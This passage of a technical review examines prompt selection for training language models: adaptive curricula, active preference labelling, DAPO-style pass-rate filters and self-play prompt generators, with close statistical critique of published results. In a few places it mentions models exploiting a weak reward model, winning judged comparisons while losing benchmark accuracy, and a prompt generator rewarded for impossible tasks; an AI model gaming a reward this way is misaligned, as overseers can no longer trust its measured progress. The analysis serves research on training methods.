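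With 400 test prompts, the curriculum's 5.7-point lead over plain training is roughly two standard errors, allowing for some seed noise. The main text reports no repeated runs. Gains on rule-based benchmarks were uneven. The two methods tied at 73.68 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the curriculum led 64.9 to 58.0 on CELLO, a test of following complex instructions.

Liu and colleagues also claim that the method converges 2.55 times faster than training without a curriculum. This figure excludes the initial scoring, in which the model writes four answers to each of the 15,000 prompts. Those 60,000 rollouts are nearly as many as the 61,440 used in the whole 120-step run. The scoring takes about two hours and the training about ten. If training without a curriculum needed all ten hours to reach a given level, the curriculum would take 3.9 hours, or 5.9 with the scoring included, which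 is 1.7 times faster. That would still be a useful saving, though not the "free lunch" that the paper calls it, and developers who train the same model repeatedly would need to do the scoring only once.

Most of the adaptive curriculum's priorities rest on old information, because a prompt's scores change only when it is drawn. The run draws 30,720 prompts from a pool of 15,000, so each comes up about twice on average. The updates are also noisy, because each averages just two answers. If the scores of individual answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1 point, the first update will typically differ from the initial four-answer average by about 0.9 points through chance alone.

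Removing the term for recent changes in reward hurt performance more than any other ablation, which suggests that the updates carry some information. A better test would run the same formula with the initial scores frozen. If the frozen version worked equally well, the benefit would come from knowing the model's starting point, as it does when a trainer drops the hardest prompts. The published baselines don't include this test.

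### Choosing what to label

Active preference learning addresses a shortage of labels rather than computation. The model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and a selection rule determines which pairs to send to a human or an expensive judge. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists ten papers on the subject published since 2023.

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) selects pairs of answers using h, the quantity from the first section that measures how much more likely training has made an answer. A large difference in h between two answers means the model strongly favors one of them. The method sends these pairs to the judge, GPT-4, because the DPO update is large when the model strongly favors the wrong answer.

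They tested the rule on two models with fewer than a billion parameters, using nine seeds for every setting. On film reviews, 256 selected labels gave a win rate of 82%, compared with 76% for 256 random ones. With 768 labels, the lead shrank to 2 points, 90% against 88%. On summaries of Reddit posts, the lead grew from 1 point at 256 labels to 4 points at 512, 60% against 56%. The 4-point lead is about 2.7 standard errors across seeds. On the Reddit task, 256 selected labels did as well as 512 random ones.

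The first batch of 128 labels showed no clear difference, as expected, because h starts at zero and leaves nothing to rank.

These gains are among the best-replicated from selection in preference training, but they hold only when both arms use the same number of labels. To choose 128 pairs, the model wrote answers to 4,000 film prompts or 2,048 Reddit prompts, while a random arm needs answers to only 128. Generating the extra answers makes sense if people supply the labels, but much less sense if a reward model can score an answer in a fraction of the time it took to write.

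Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that random selection can fail. If 9,999 of 10,000 prompts teach the same lesson and one teaches a different lesson, a trainer who collects 500 labels at random will probably never see the odd prompt, and the learned reward will rank its two answers the wrong way round. In their construction, the loss on that prompt is log(9,999), or 9.2 reward units. Their algorithm requests labels where earlier labels leave the most uncertainty, and its worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels.

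The proof concerns performance on the worst prompt, where random selection does badly. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts in this example, random selection loses less than 0.001, so it barely changes the average that most benchmarks report. Failure on one rare prompt may be harmless in a writing assistant but serious in a safety test, so the right standard depends on the use.

Models trained with this selection beat those trained with random selection by 60 to 40 on both film reviews and dialogue. The dialogue test favoured selection by design. To highlight the importance of careful selection, Das and colleagues built its training set so that 56% of pairs were near-ties, compared with 43% in the source data, which gave the selection rule more useless pairs to avoid.

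### The same idea with newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the model keeps writing new answers as it trains. The selection rule first picks the prompts with the most varied answers, measured by entropy, and then the pairs with the largest difference in h. Muldrew and colleagues had tried the same combination and found it about as good as h alone. The new experiments covered four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, data on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and several judges. Both arms had the same labelling and training budgets.

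Active selection showed no consistent advantage over random selection. With Qwen3-1.7B and a strong reward model, both methods won between 50% and 60% of comparisons against the starting model, with no meaningful difference. Random selection was also competitive with Qwen2.5-7B when models from the GPT-5 family supplied the labels. Active selection added a wall-clock overhead of about 20 times per cycle of labelling and updating.

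Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models need so little adjustment that training on almost any sample of their own answers is enough. This would explain why Muldrew and colleagues saw gains from selection with small, older models and a few hundred labels. However, the studies also differ in their training procedures. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, so their result provides little evidence about other methods, such as dropping the hardest prompts.

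Selection did seem to help where training was fragile. On the harmlessness task with Gemma-2B, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The standard deviations for random selection were 15.9 and 14.1 points, so some runs probably collapsed and others didn't. For example, if one run in three lost 28 points and the others lost none, the mean and standard deviation would be close to those for the first judge. If a third of runs collapse, there is a 30% chance that none of three runs will, whatever the method, so a few seeds can't establish that selection prevents collapse. Still, the pattern resembles eva's longer runs, where only the human-prompt arm collapsed.

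### When a wide spread of rewards is useful

Many selection rules favour prompts whose answers receive different rewards. A short derivation shows why. Let s be the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make an answer more likely, let r be the answer's reward, and let r̄ be the average reward for the prompt. The gradient of the average reward is

g = E[ (r − r̄) s ],

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its length:

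|g| ≤ SD(r) × √E|s|².

If the rewards have a small standard deviation, the gradient must be small, even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly. For the landlord emails, the standard deviation falls from 0.25 at the start of training to about 0.011 once all four emails are nearly equally good. The limit on the gradient is then 22 times lower, if s has stayed the same size.

The inequality sets an upper limit on the size of the update, so a wide spread allows a large update but doesn't guarantee a useful one. It describes plain policy gradients, and the link between spread and training speed is weaker in GRPO and DPO, for the reasons given in the first section.

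The reward model's errors also spread the scores, which is a larger problem and affects eva's reward gap too. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. For one prompt, true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the error 0.1. For another, the figures are reversed. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.32 for both prompts, so a rule based on spread will treat them alike. But when the best and worst answers score 0.7 apart, the expected difference in true quality is 0.63 for the first prompt and 0.07 for the second. On the second prompt, the higher-scoring answer is actually worse about 30% of the time.

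Selection can also concentrate such errors. If 90% of prompts have a true gap of 0.3, and the other 10% have a gap of 0.9 that is entirely error, then drawing prompts in proportion to their gaps raises the share of errors in the training set from 10% to 25%. Sampling more answers doesn't solve this, because the reward model will make the same kinds of mistakes on the new answers.

Whether uncertainty is a reason to pick a prompt or to avoid it depends on where the label comes from. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) selects prompts on which the preference model has high epistemic uncertainty, and favors prompts unlike those already chosen. This makes sense when a person supplies the label, because the model can learn from it. In most of the curricula covered here, a fixed reward model supplies both the selection signal and the training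 label. The new labels don't correct the reward model's errors, and selecting the prompts it is uncertain about would train the solver on those errors.

When Oh and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small and deliberately weak reward model, as the judge, some trained models won more than 90% of comparisons according to that judge, but their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. This happened with both random and active selection. The experiment doesn't show whether selecting by reward spread makes the problem worse, because the active rule used the solver's own preferences rather than the judge's scores. A direct test would select prompts by a weak judge's reward spread, train on its labels, and evaluate the result with a much stronger judge.

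Until someone runs that test, a trainer who selects prompts by reward gap can check whether a second reward model also scores the first model's top answer above its bottom one, and by a similar margin. Xiao and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.72 between two reward models' estimates of prompt difficulty, which is encouraging for rules based on mean reward. But two models can rate a prompt as similarly hard and still score different answers highest, so this correlation doesn't show that their gaps match.

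## Does filtering by pass rate or reward variance help when answers can be checked?

When a program can check the answers, filtering out uninformative prompts usually helps a model learn more from each update. Whether it also saves computation depends on the filter. The best-known filter, DAPO's, generates more rollouts to fill each batch with useful prompts, while others try to predict which prompts will be useful and skip the rest. The evidence that filtering raises the final score is weaker. In the largest study, two filters seemed at first to raise the level where performance plateaus, but in longer runs they mostly made training faster.

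### How the main filters work

In mathematics and coding, a trainer can count a prompt's right answers to see whether its rollouts are all correct or all incorrect. The filters differ mainly in how many rollouts they use to check this.

DAPO generates every answer first. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, call the procedure dynamic sampling:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the current model writes 16 answers to each.
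2. A checker compares every answer with the known solution.
3. The trainer discards each prompt with 0 or 16 right answers and puts the others in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds fewer than 512 prompts, the trainer draws another batch and repeats the first three steps.
5. Once the buffer is full, the optimiser takes 16 gradient steps on its contents, and the updated model starts on the next batch.

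Every update therefore uses 512 prompts with mixed results, however many rollouts that takes. Another variant drops prompts whose rollouts all pass or all fail, without replacing them. It needs no extra rollouts, but its batches shrink over time.

A band filter also removes some prompts that would have produced an update. With eight rollouts, a band from 25% to 75% keeps prompts with two to six right answers, so it removes a prompt with only one. Bae and colleagues favour this emphasis on intermediate difficulty.

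Screening generates a few answers to a prompt first, four to eight in *SPEED-RL* (2025), and completes the group only if the prompt qualifies. Suppose a full group has 16 answers and the screen requires mixed results among the first four. A problem that the model always solves then takes four answers instead of 16. But a problem with a 90% pass rate gets through the screen only 34% of the time, whereas a full group would give mixed results 81% of the time. So screening also loses some useful prompts, mostly those with pass rates near 0% or 100%.

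Other methods predict a prompt's value before generating any responses. GRESO does this from the prompt's history. *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) describes GRESO's rule as a stochastic backoff, based on the observation that many easy prompts stay uninformative throughout training. A simple backoff rule might halve a prompt's chance of being used after each consecutive unanimous group. After three such groups, the trainer would use the prompt one-eighth as often, which saves most of its rollouts but still lets it return if its results become mixed again.

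Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL) trains a second model to predict pass rates and prioritises prompts with a predicted rate near 50%. *Actor-Curator* (2026) compares it with uniform sampling and with a curriculum that learns which problems to pick. Each arm used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the same update rule. The learned curriculum reached a higher peak score than PCL within 100 updates, and it matched or beat uniform sampling in far fewer updates. The comparison matches the number of updates but not the training time. It also reports the best of about ten evaluations per run, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate more.

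The last design, by Zhang and Stratos, permanently removes a prompt once more than 80% of its rollouts are correct. With eight rollouts per prompt, that takes at least seven correct answers, which a prompt with a true pass rate of 70% gets 26% of the time. Permanent removal based on one group of rollouts will therefore discard some prompts that the model hasn't mastered.

The assumption behind retiring solved prompts, that the model will keep solving them, seems sound. Wan and colleagues followed 1,000 training prompts through a run and found that those the model always solved at the start mostly stayed in the high-accuracy groups. Waiting for a second good result before retiring a prompt would avoid many mistaken retirements with little extra computation.

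### What DAPO gains and what it costs

Yu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics problems. With plain GRPO, the model scored 30% on AIME 2024. Four changes to the loss and the handling of overlong answers raised the score to 42%. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50%, the largest gain from any of the five changes.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so eight points correspond to 2.4 problems. Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which removes most of the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs, and they report one score per configuration. Dynamic sampling might also have produced a smaller or larger gain if they had added it to plain GRPO, before the other changes.

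The two arms also used different numbers of rollouts. The paper's main comparison has the same problem. It reports 50% against 47% for an earlier DeepSeek model, in half the training steps, but a step with dynamic sampling can require several times as many rollouts as an ordinary one.

Yu and colleagues reply that the extra rollouts add little time. When all machines must wait for the slowest answer before an update, a few very long answers determine how long generation takes, and the extra answers can run on machines that would otherwise be idle. In their runs, dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy sooner because it needed fewer updates.

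Wan and colleagues measured a larger overhead. On mathematics, their GRPO run generated 677,000 rollouts in 41 hours, and their DAPO run generated 1,921,000 in 63.5 hours. DAPO therefore generated 2.8 times as many rollouts in only 1.55 times the hours, which partly supports the argument about idle machines. On the two other tasks, DAPO took 1.74 and 1.56 times as long as GRPO. If an update takes 1.55 times as long, the filter saves time only if the model reaches the target score in at most about 65% as many updates.

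In the same experiments, the benefit to scores varied. The planning task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, and the geometry task was to solve problems with diagrams.

| Task and model | GRPO | DAPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.6 | 54.2 | +2.6 |
| Planning, 1.5 billion | 49.4 | 58.2 | +8.8 |
| Planning, 7 billion | 60.5 | 68.1 | +7.6 |
| Geometry, 3 billion | 39.8 | 42.7 | +2.9 |
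| Geometry, 7 billion | 44.0 | 44.0 | 0.0 |

DAPO also changes how far one update can raise the probability of an unlikely word, so the filter may not explain all of these differences. There is also no control that gives GRPO as many rollouts as DAPO.

Zhang and Stratos compare GRPO and DAPO at closer to equal running times. They trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of two mathematics collections and report that their experiments ran for six days on eight A100 chips. GRPO completed 200 rounds of generation and DAPO completed 80. Over six benchmarks, GRPO averaged 60.3% and DAPO 61.8%, up from 46.4% before training. On AIME 2025, however, GRPO led by 48.3% to 35.8%. At roughly equal running times, DAPO's filter and its other changes together gained 1.5 points on average, which could easily be noise.

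Few experiments measure the whole trade-off. Gholipour and colleagues distinguish methods that reduce the compute needed to generate rollouts from methods that reduce the number of rollouts needed for learning. Only 12 of the 80 methods they compare have reported gains of both kinds.

### Is a narrower filter better?

If prompts near a 50% pass rate give the largest updates, a trainer might do well to concentrate on them. Wan and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 8B with answers limited to about 4,000 tokens. They compared three ways of choosing fresh prompts:

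- a range filter, which removes only unanimous prompts
- a centred filter, which favours pass rates near 50%
- random retention of 60% of prompts, chosen to resemble the 40% to 60% that the other filters keep

The centred filter weights prompts by pass rate using a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, so a prompt answered correctly in one of eight attempts gets only 17% of the weight of one answered correctly in four. Models trained with this filter learned fastest at first but finished below those trained with the range filter. Wan and colleagues suggest that the centred filter removed too many prompts that were slightly easier or harder than average but still informative.

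The random arm collapsed after 150 updates. Wan and colleagues blame prompts with only wrong answers, which they say make those answers less likely without making a right one more likely. But all the advantages in such a group are zero, so the reward can't make any of its answers more or less likely. Two other terms in the loss, called regularisers, can still act on these prompts: the penalty for moving away from the starting model and a bonus for varied output.

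In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in models that act over several turns. They sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and split each gradient into a part from the reward and a part from the regularisers. The reward part grew with the variance while the regulariser part stayed the same size, so the update on low-variance prompts has little to do with the task. Wang and colleagues argue that this produces "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning looks varied but hardly depends on the question.

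A filter that removes low-variance prompts from the whole loss also removes these regulariser-driven updates, but turning the regularisers off may work better. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) describes tests with GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 256 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt. On hard problems, applying the zero-variance filter to the regularisers reduced instability but didn't eliminate it. Training was most stable without regularisers.

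The collapse is also weak evidence against a fixed prompt set. Wan and colleagues ran all three filters inside their own method, which fills part of each batch with prompts and answers from earlier updates. Their plain GRPO runs also trained on unanimous prompts and finished with large gains. The arms also had unequal numbers of useful prompts. If half of the fresh prompts were unanimous, the range filter would keep 50% of the batch, all of it useful, while random retention would keep 60% of the batch, but only half of that (30% of the batch) would be useful.

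Zhang and Stratos tested a stricter filter on easy prompts. Their method, ReNCE, splits the sampled answers to each prompt into the highest-scoring ones and the rest, then raises the probability of each top answer relative to the rest. It resembles DPO with several rejected answers. They trained both ReNCE and DAPO with two filters. One removed only prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong, and the other also removed prompts with more than half of their answers right.

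| Method | Prompts removed | Average of six benchmarks | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNCE | Unanimous only | 58.9 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| ReNCE | Also those above 50% right | 63.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| DAPO | Unanimous only | 61.8 | 49.2 | 35.8 |
| DAPO | Also those above 50% right | 61.5 | 44.2 | 43.3 |

The stricter ceiling raised ReNCE's average by 4.1 points and left DAPO's almost unchanged. About two-thirds of ReNCE's gain comes from the two AIME tests, where a gain of 8.3 points amounts to 2.5 problems. These tests are unstable, as DAPO's score fell 5 points on one and rose 7.5 on the other under the stricter ceiling.

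Some evidence suggests the difference between the methods is real. With the looser filter, ReNCE improved at first and then diverged, and Zhang and Stratos saw similar instability in a version of DPO that trains on fresh rollouts. That version averaged 57.8%, while ReNCE with a DPO-like pairwise loss and the stricter ceiling averaged 60.2%. The two runs differ in other ways, including a penalty that limits each update, so the filter may not explain the 2.4-point gap. If explicit comparisons between answers need stricter filtering than group advantages do, the choice of optimiser matters as much as the choice of filter.

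*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO already filters too much. With a fixed number of rollouts per prompt, the model seldom produces a right answer to hard problems, so DAPO discards them and trains on a narrow band of medium difficulty. The paper proposes sampling more answers for these hard problems.

Filtering does make little use of hard problems, but plain GRPO has the same bias, since it also learns nothing from a group with no right answers. DAPO replaces the discarded groups with more randomly drawn problems, so the mix of problems that contribute to training stays the same on average. With 16 rollouts, a problem with a 5% pass rate still produces both right and wrong answers 56% of the time. At a 1% pass rate, this falls to 15%, and the remedy could make a real difference there.

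Wan and colleagues found that returning to hard prompts helps. Their full method saves prompts that the model almost never solved and retries them every few updates. On the planning task with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing this step lowered the average score from 60.3% to 47.8%, slightly below plain GRPO. A filter that permanently removed hard prompts would have lost that benefit.

### Filtering at large compute

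The most informative test plots performance against GPU-hours, so that each method pays for its own rollouts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits each run with the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ),

where R(C) is the pass rate on held-out problems after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the point at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply performance rises around it. With B = 2, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid. A filter that raises A produces a better final model. One that changes only B or C_mid changes how soon the model gets there.

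The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems, with 48 prompts per batch and 16 rollouts per prompt. One filter dropped unanimous prompts without replacing them, and the other retired prompts with a pass rate of at least 90%. In the first round of tests, which ran for about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, each filter raised the fitted ceiling. But the fits normally exclude the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which leaves only 2,000 to 2,500 GPU-hours of data for projecting the ceiling.

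The researchers then combined both filters with several other improvements in a recipe called ScaleRL. They removed one component at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions approached a similar performance ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. They concluded that a data curriculum mostly changes how efficiently a model learns, not how good it eventually becomes.

Both results can be true. The first tests added a filter to a weaker recipe, while the later ones removed it from a recipe whose other parts may have made up for its absence. A developer with a less refined set-up might therefore gain more from filtering than these long runs suggest.

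The first filter, which drops unanimous prompts, changes the size of the update but not its direction, because the base recipe has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Common optimisers such as Adam cancel much of a steady change in scale, so part of the filter's benefit might come from keeping the update size steady as the share of unanimous prompts changes.

Generating more answers per prompt can also avoid unanimous groups. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, describes doing this instead of discarding groups. Widening the model's exploration reduced the share of zero-variance prompts by 17%, and after further changes only about 5% of groups had no variance. A perfect filter could then save at most about 5% of the rollouts.

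A low share of unanimous groups doesn't necessarily mean faster learning, however. Take problems with a 90% pass rate and a budget of 4,096 rollouts:

| Rollouts per prompt | Prompts | Share with mixed results | Prompts with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 57% | 292 |
| 16 | 256 | 81% | 209 |
| 32 | 128 | 97% | 124 |

Larger groups waste fewer prompts but also cover fewer. These effects nearly cancel. Averaged over all the groups that a prompt with pass rate p could produce, Bay and Yearick's weight of k(G − k)/G² for a group with k right answers comes to

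p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G).

If the trainer averages the update over all prompts, including those whose rollouts all pass or all fail, the expected weight is 0.079 with eight rollouts and 0.087 with 32, a difference of only 11%. Similarly, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports almost identical curves for 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per prompt when the total number of rollouts stays fixed. The share of zero-variance prompts is therefore a poor measure of how much a filter could help, which depends on the learning signal per GPU-hour.

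### When filtering or ordering makes no difference

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling with eight rollouts per prompt improved the training objective but not the model's accuracy, and that it required more computation per step. The paper attributes the lack of improvement in accuracy to filtering, which it says can remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only worse ones. DAPO's filter keeps or drops a prompt together with all its answers, so the experiment may have tested a different filter.

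The null results are clearer for curricula that order prompts in advance. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tested several easy-to-hard schedules on deductive reasoning, with GRPO and with training on example solutions. No schedule consistently beat uniform sampling across models and datasets, and the differences were negligible compared with the effect of training. The schedules also had little effect on answer length.

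*Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) found a different winner on each of three tasks.

| Task | Measure of difficulty | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Number of blank cells | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Synthetic arithmetic (iGSM) | Number of reasoning steps | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Coding | Another model's pass rate | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

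The three schedules' average scores across the tasks are within 1.3 points of one another. Easy-to-hard training did best on Sudoku, so order may matter for some tasks, but a developer can't predict which ones from these results.

Fixed difficulty scores may be part of the problem. *Learning Like Humans* (2025) examined checkpoints from a training run that followed a planned order and found that the model's difficulty ranking of the problems moved further from the original ranking as training continued. Its proposed solution is to re-rank only the next batch, which takes much less compute than re-ranking the whole pool. The change in ranking may explain why Bae and colleagues report consistent gains from filtering on current pass rates but none from using the starting model's scores.

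### Why the results may not carry over to preferences

When a checker marks each answer right or wrong, the reward variance across eight rollouts is either zero, which makes the prompt useless, or at least 7/64 (about 0.11). The trainer therefore doesn't have to choose a threshold to separate useful prompts from useless ones. A reward model rarely gives all eight rollouts exactly the same score, so DAPO's rule of dropping prompts with tied rewards would remove almost none.

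Noise makes it hard to choose a substitute threshold. Suppose eight emails to the landlord are equally good, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The best and worst scores will differ by about 0.28 on average, or about 0.35 with 16 emails, so a cut-off for the reward gap has to change with the number of rollouts. Cut-offs for the gap and the variance also depend on the scale of the reward model's scores, because doubling every score doubles the gap and quadruples the variance.

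Even a small extra reward can give different scores to answers that are all wrong. Zhang and Stratos give 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the required format, and 0 for anything else. If all eight answers are wrong but three have the right format, those three count as the best. The prompt passes the filter with a "positive" share of 3/8, and training raises the probability of wrong answers. Yu and colleagues avoid this by counting right answers instead of comparing total rewards, but preference training has no such count.

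Trainers can rank prompts by reward variance instead of setting a fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues keep the highest-variance prompts until they account for a chosen share of the batch's total variance. If four prompts have variances of 0.25, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01 and the share is 80%, the trainer keeps the first two. Wang and colleagues report better performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. But the rule keeps some prompts even when every prompt's responses receive nearly equal rewards, and if the reward model is noisy, those may be the prompts with the largest reward errors.

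A trainer could instead create a pass rate by counting how many answers score above a reference answer. Each answer then passes or fails, but the result depends on the reference. In the first section's example, the four later emails scored 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91. All four pass if the reference email scores 0.55, so the filter drops the prompt. Only two pass if it scores 0.895, and the prompt looks ideal. For the same reason, there is no natural score at which a prompt counts as mastered, and a model that keeps gaining reward on a prompt may be learning to exploit the reward model.

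Filtering can also interfere with the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Yu and colleagues removed this penalty because a model has to change a lot to learn long reasoning, but preference training is meant to improve a model without moving it too far. If a filter removes nearly tied prompts from the whole loss, the penalty no longer limits how far the model moves on them. A trainer could drop only the reward on those prompts and keep the penalty, but Wang and colleagues blame template collapse on updates driven by the regularisers alone.

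## Do trained prompt generators beat fixed data?

Trained prompt generators have roughly matched fixed data so far, but no published experiment seems to show that they beat it with equal computation. The generator is itself trained, with a reward for prompts that suit the solver. In almost every experiment, the solver improves on its starting model, and in several it matches a model trained on a fixed set. These results give a developer who already has good prompts little reason to switch, because the generators use far more computation.

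### How a creator learns what to write

Eva's creator follows fixed instructions, so only the choice of prompts to rewrite depends on the solver. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train the creator itself, which they call the challenger. It starts as a copy of the solver and writes mathematics questions from scratch. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If a share p of the answers agree with that one, the challenger's reward is

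1 − 2|p − ½|.

Suppose four questions get agreement of 100%, 90%, 70% and 50%. Their rewards are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and subtracting the mean of 0.45 gives advantages of −0.45, −0.25, +0.15 and +0.55. GRPO then makes the challenger more likely to write questions like those with 50% or 70% agreement. A fixed instruction such as "add another reasoning step" would keep producing the same mixture. The challenger is also penalized for repetition, so if 32 of the 128 questions in a batch are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.25.

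Other systems aim at different levels of difficulty. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write and solve small programming puzzles, which a computer checks by running the code. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers general instruction following and uses a reward model to score the answers. The table shows each creator's reward, with agreement counted as success in R-Zero and scores assumed to range from 0 to 1 in Language Self-Play.

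| Solver's success rate or mean score | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Language Self-Play, basic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The basic version of Language Self-Play rewards the prompt generator most for prompts that the solver always answers badly, including impossible ones. After 1,000 iterations, one of its prompts was for a submarine that dives to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. The full version adds a quality score to the rewards of both the generator and the solver. A frozen copy of the starting model gives up to seven points for criteria such as a clear request and a useful answer, which makes impossible prompts less rewarding.

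Huang and colleagues justify their 50% target with a bound from Bae and colleagues, but that bound holds only approximately, as discussed in the first section. Absolute Zero favors much harder tasks, which also suggests that there is no settled theory of where the peak should be.

### Scores against a fixed set

*SCOPE* applies R-Zero's formula to open-ended tasks such as long answers, summaries, plans and creative writing. Its challenger writes each task from a Wikipedia article that the solver doesn't see. A frozen copy of the starting model turns the article into a list of criteria, and an answer's score is the share of criteria it meets. The mean score replaces p in the formula, but a middling mean doesn't guarantee that the scores vary (see the first section).

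The table compares the final scores with those of models trained on fixed data. Each method uses different tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method and starting model | Before training | Fixed data | Trained generator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Self-Play, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.3 | 40.9 | 40.6 | −0.3 |
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 | +1.4 |
| SCOPE, Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 | +1.6 |
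| SCOPE, OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 | −0.5 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.58 | 48.99 | 49.07 | +0.08 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.64 | 53.15 | 53.62 | +0.47 |

All six models improved by about 5 points or more from their starting scores, and each finished within 2 points of its fixed-data counterpart. Each comparison has its own problems, though, so the evidence for parity is weaker than it looks.

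### Language Self-Play

The fixed-data arm used GRPO on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, with the same reward model. The scores are win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval's prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, so they aren't comparable with eva's AlpacaEval results. The starting model gets 33.3% because it would win, tie and lose equally often against itself.

Self-play's 0.3-point deficit is well within the noise, but the experiment is too small to show that the methods are equal. With 805 prompts, the paired standard error is about 1.7 points, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to +3.1, before accounting for variation between seeds. Fixed data gained only 7.6 points, so self-play may have gained as little as half that. Kuba and colleagues don't report seeds, or how many prompts and rollouts each arm used.

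An OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, starting from 175 human-written examples. The experiment therefore compares a generator that learns during training with the saved output of an older one, and provides little evidence about prompts that people wrote.

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that self-play can be more effective than data-driven training. The evidence is a second experiment, which applied Language Self-Play to the model already trained with GRPO on Alpaca. The model's win rate rose from 40.9% to 43.1%, whereas the basic version of Language Self-Play lowered it to 40.0%. The experiment didn't include a model that continued GRPO on Alpaca for the same time, so the gain shows only that further training helped.

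Most of the 2.2-point rise also came from one small part of the test. On the 80 Vicuna prompts, which are conversational and open-ended, the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, or 14 more wins. If the overall figure counts all 805 prompts equally, total wins rose by about 18, which leaves a net gain of about four on the other 725. Results got worse on the Koala prompts, which come from chatbot users. Kuba and colleagues suspect that the challenger's orderly style of prompt caused the decline.

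### SCOPE

SCOPE's fixed-data arm trained with GRPO on about 9,000 curated prompts. The self-play arm ran for three rounds, each with 20 updates for the challenger and 20 for the solver. The same frozen model judged the answers in both arms. The results are single scores without error bars.

On average across the three models, SCOPE leads by 0.8 points. Most of the lead comes from creative writing, one of the eight benchmarks, where SCOPE is ahead by 2.0, 7.4 and 5.9 points. On the other seven, it leads by an average of 1.3 and 0.8 points for the Qwen models but trails by 1.4 for OLMo, which leaves an overall lead of about 0.2 points. Writing is one of the four task types that SCOPE's challenger produces, while the curated prompts come largely from research questions. Adding some writing tasks to the fixed set might have closed the gap.

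The two arms differ in their scoring criteria as well as their prompts. Stronger outside models wrote the criteria for the curated prompts, while SCOPE's own judge wrote criteria from the source articles. The result is the best evidence for parity on open-ended tasks, but it compares whole training recipes, so it doesn't show whether the generated prompts are as good as the curated ones.

### R-Zero and Absolute Zero

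For R-Zero, the fixed set was math12k, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. The scores in the table are averages over seven benchmarks and come from a graph. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the graph shows R-Zero just ahead of human data, but a separate table in the paper shows it 0.6 points behind (49.93 against 50.55). The graph also gives 50.55 as the score of a model that had one round of R-Zero before training on human data, so one of the two may be mislabelled.

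Training with R-Zero and then on human data beat training on human data alone by up to 2.35 points for the smaller model and 3.69 for the larger, though the smaller model's gain had shrunk to 0.6 points after the third round. Huang and colleagues see R-Zero as an amplifier for human data. But the models trained on both also received up to 45 more updates, so a fair comparison would need a control that spent those extra updates on math12k.

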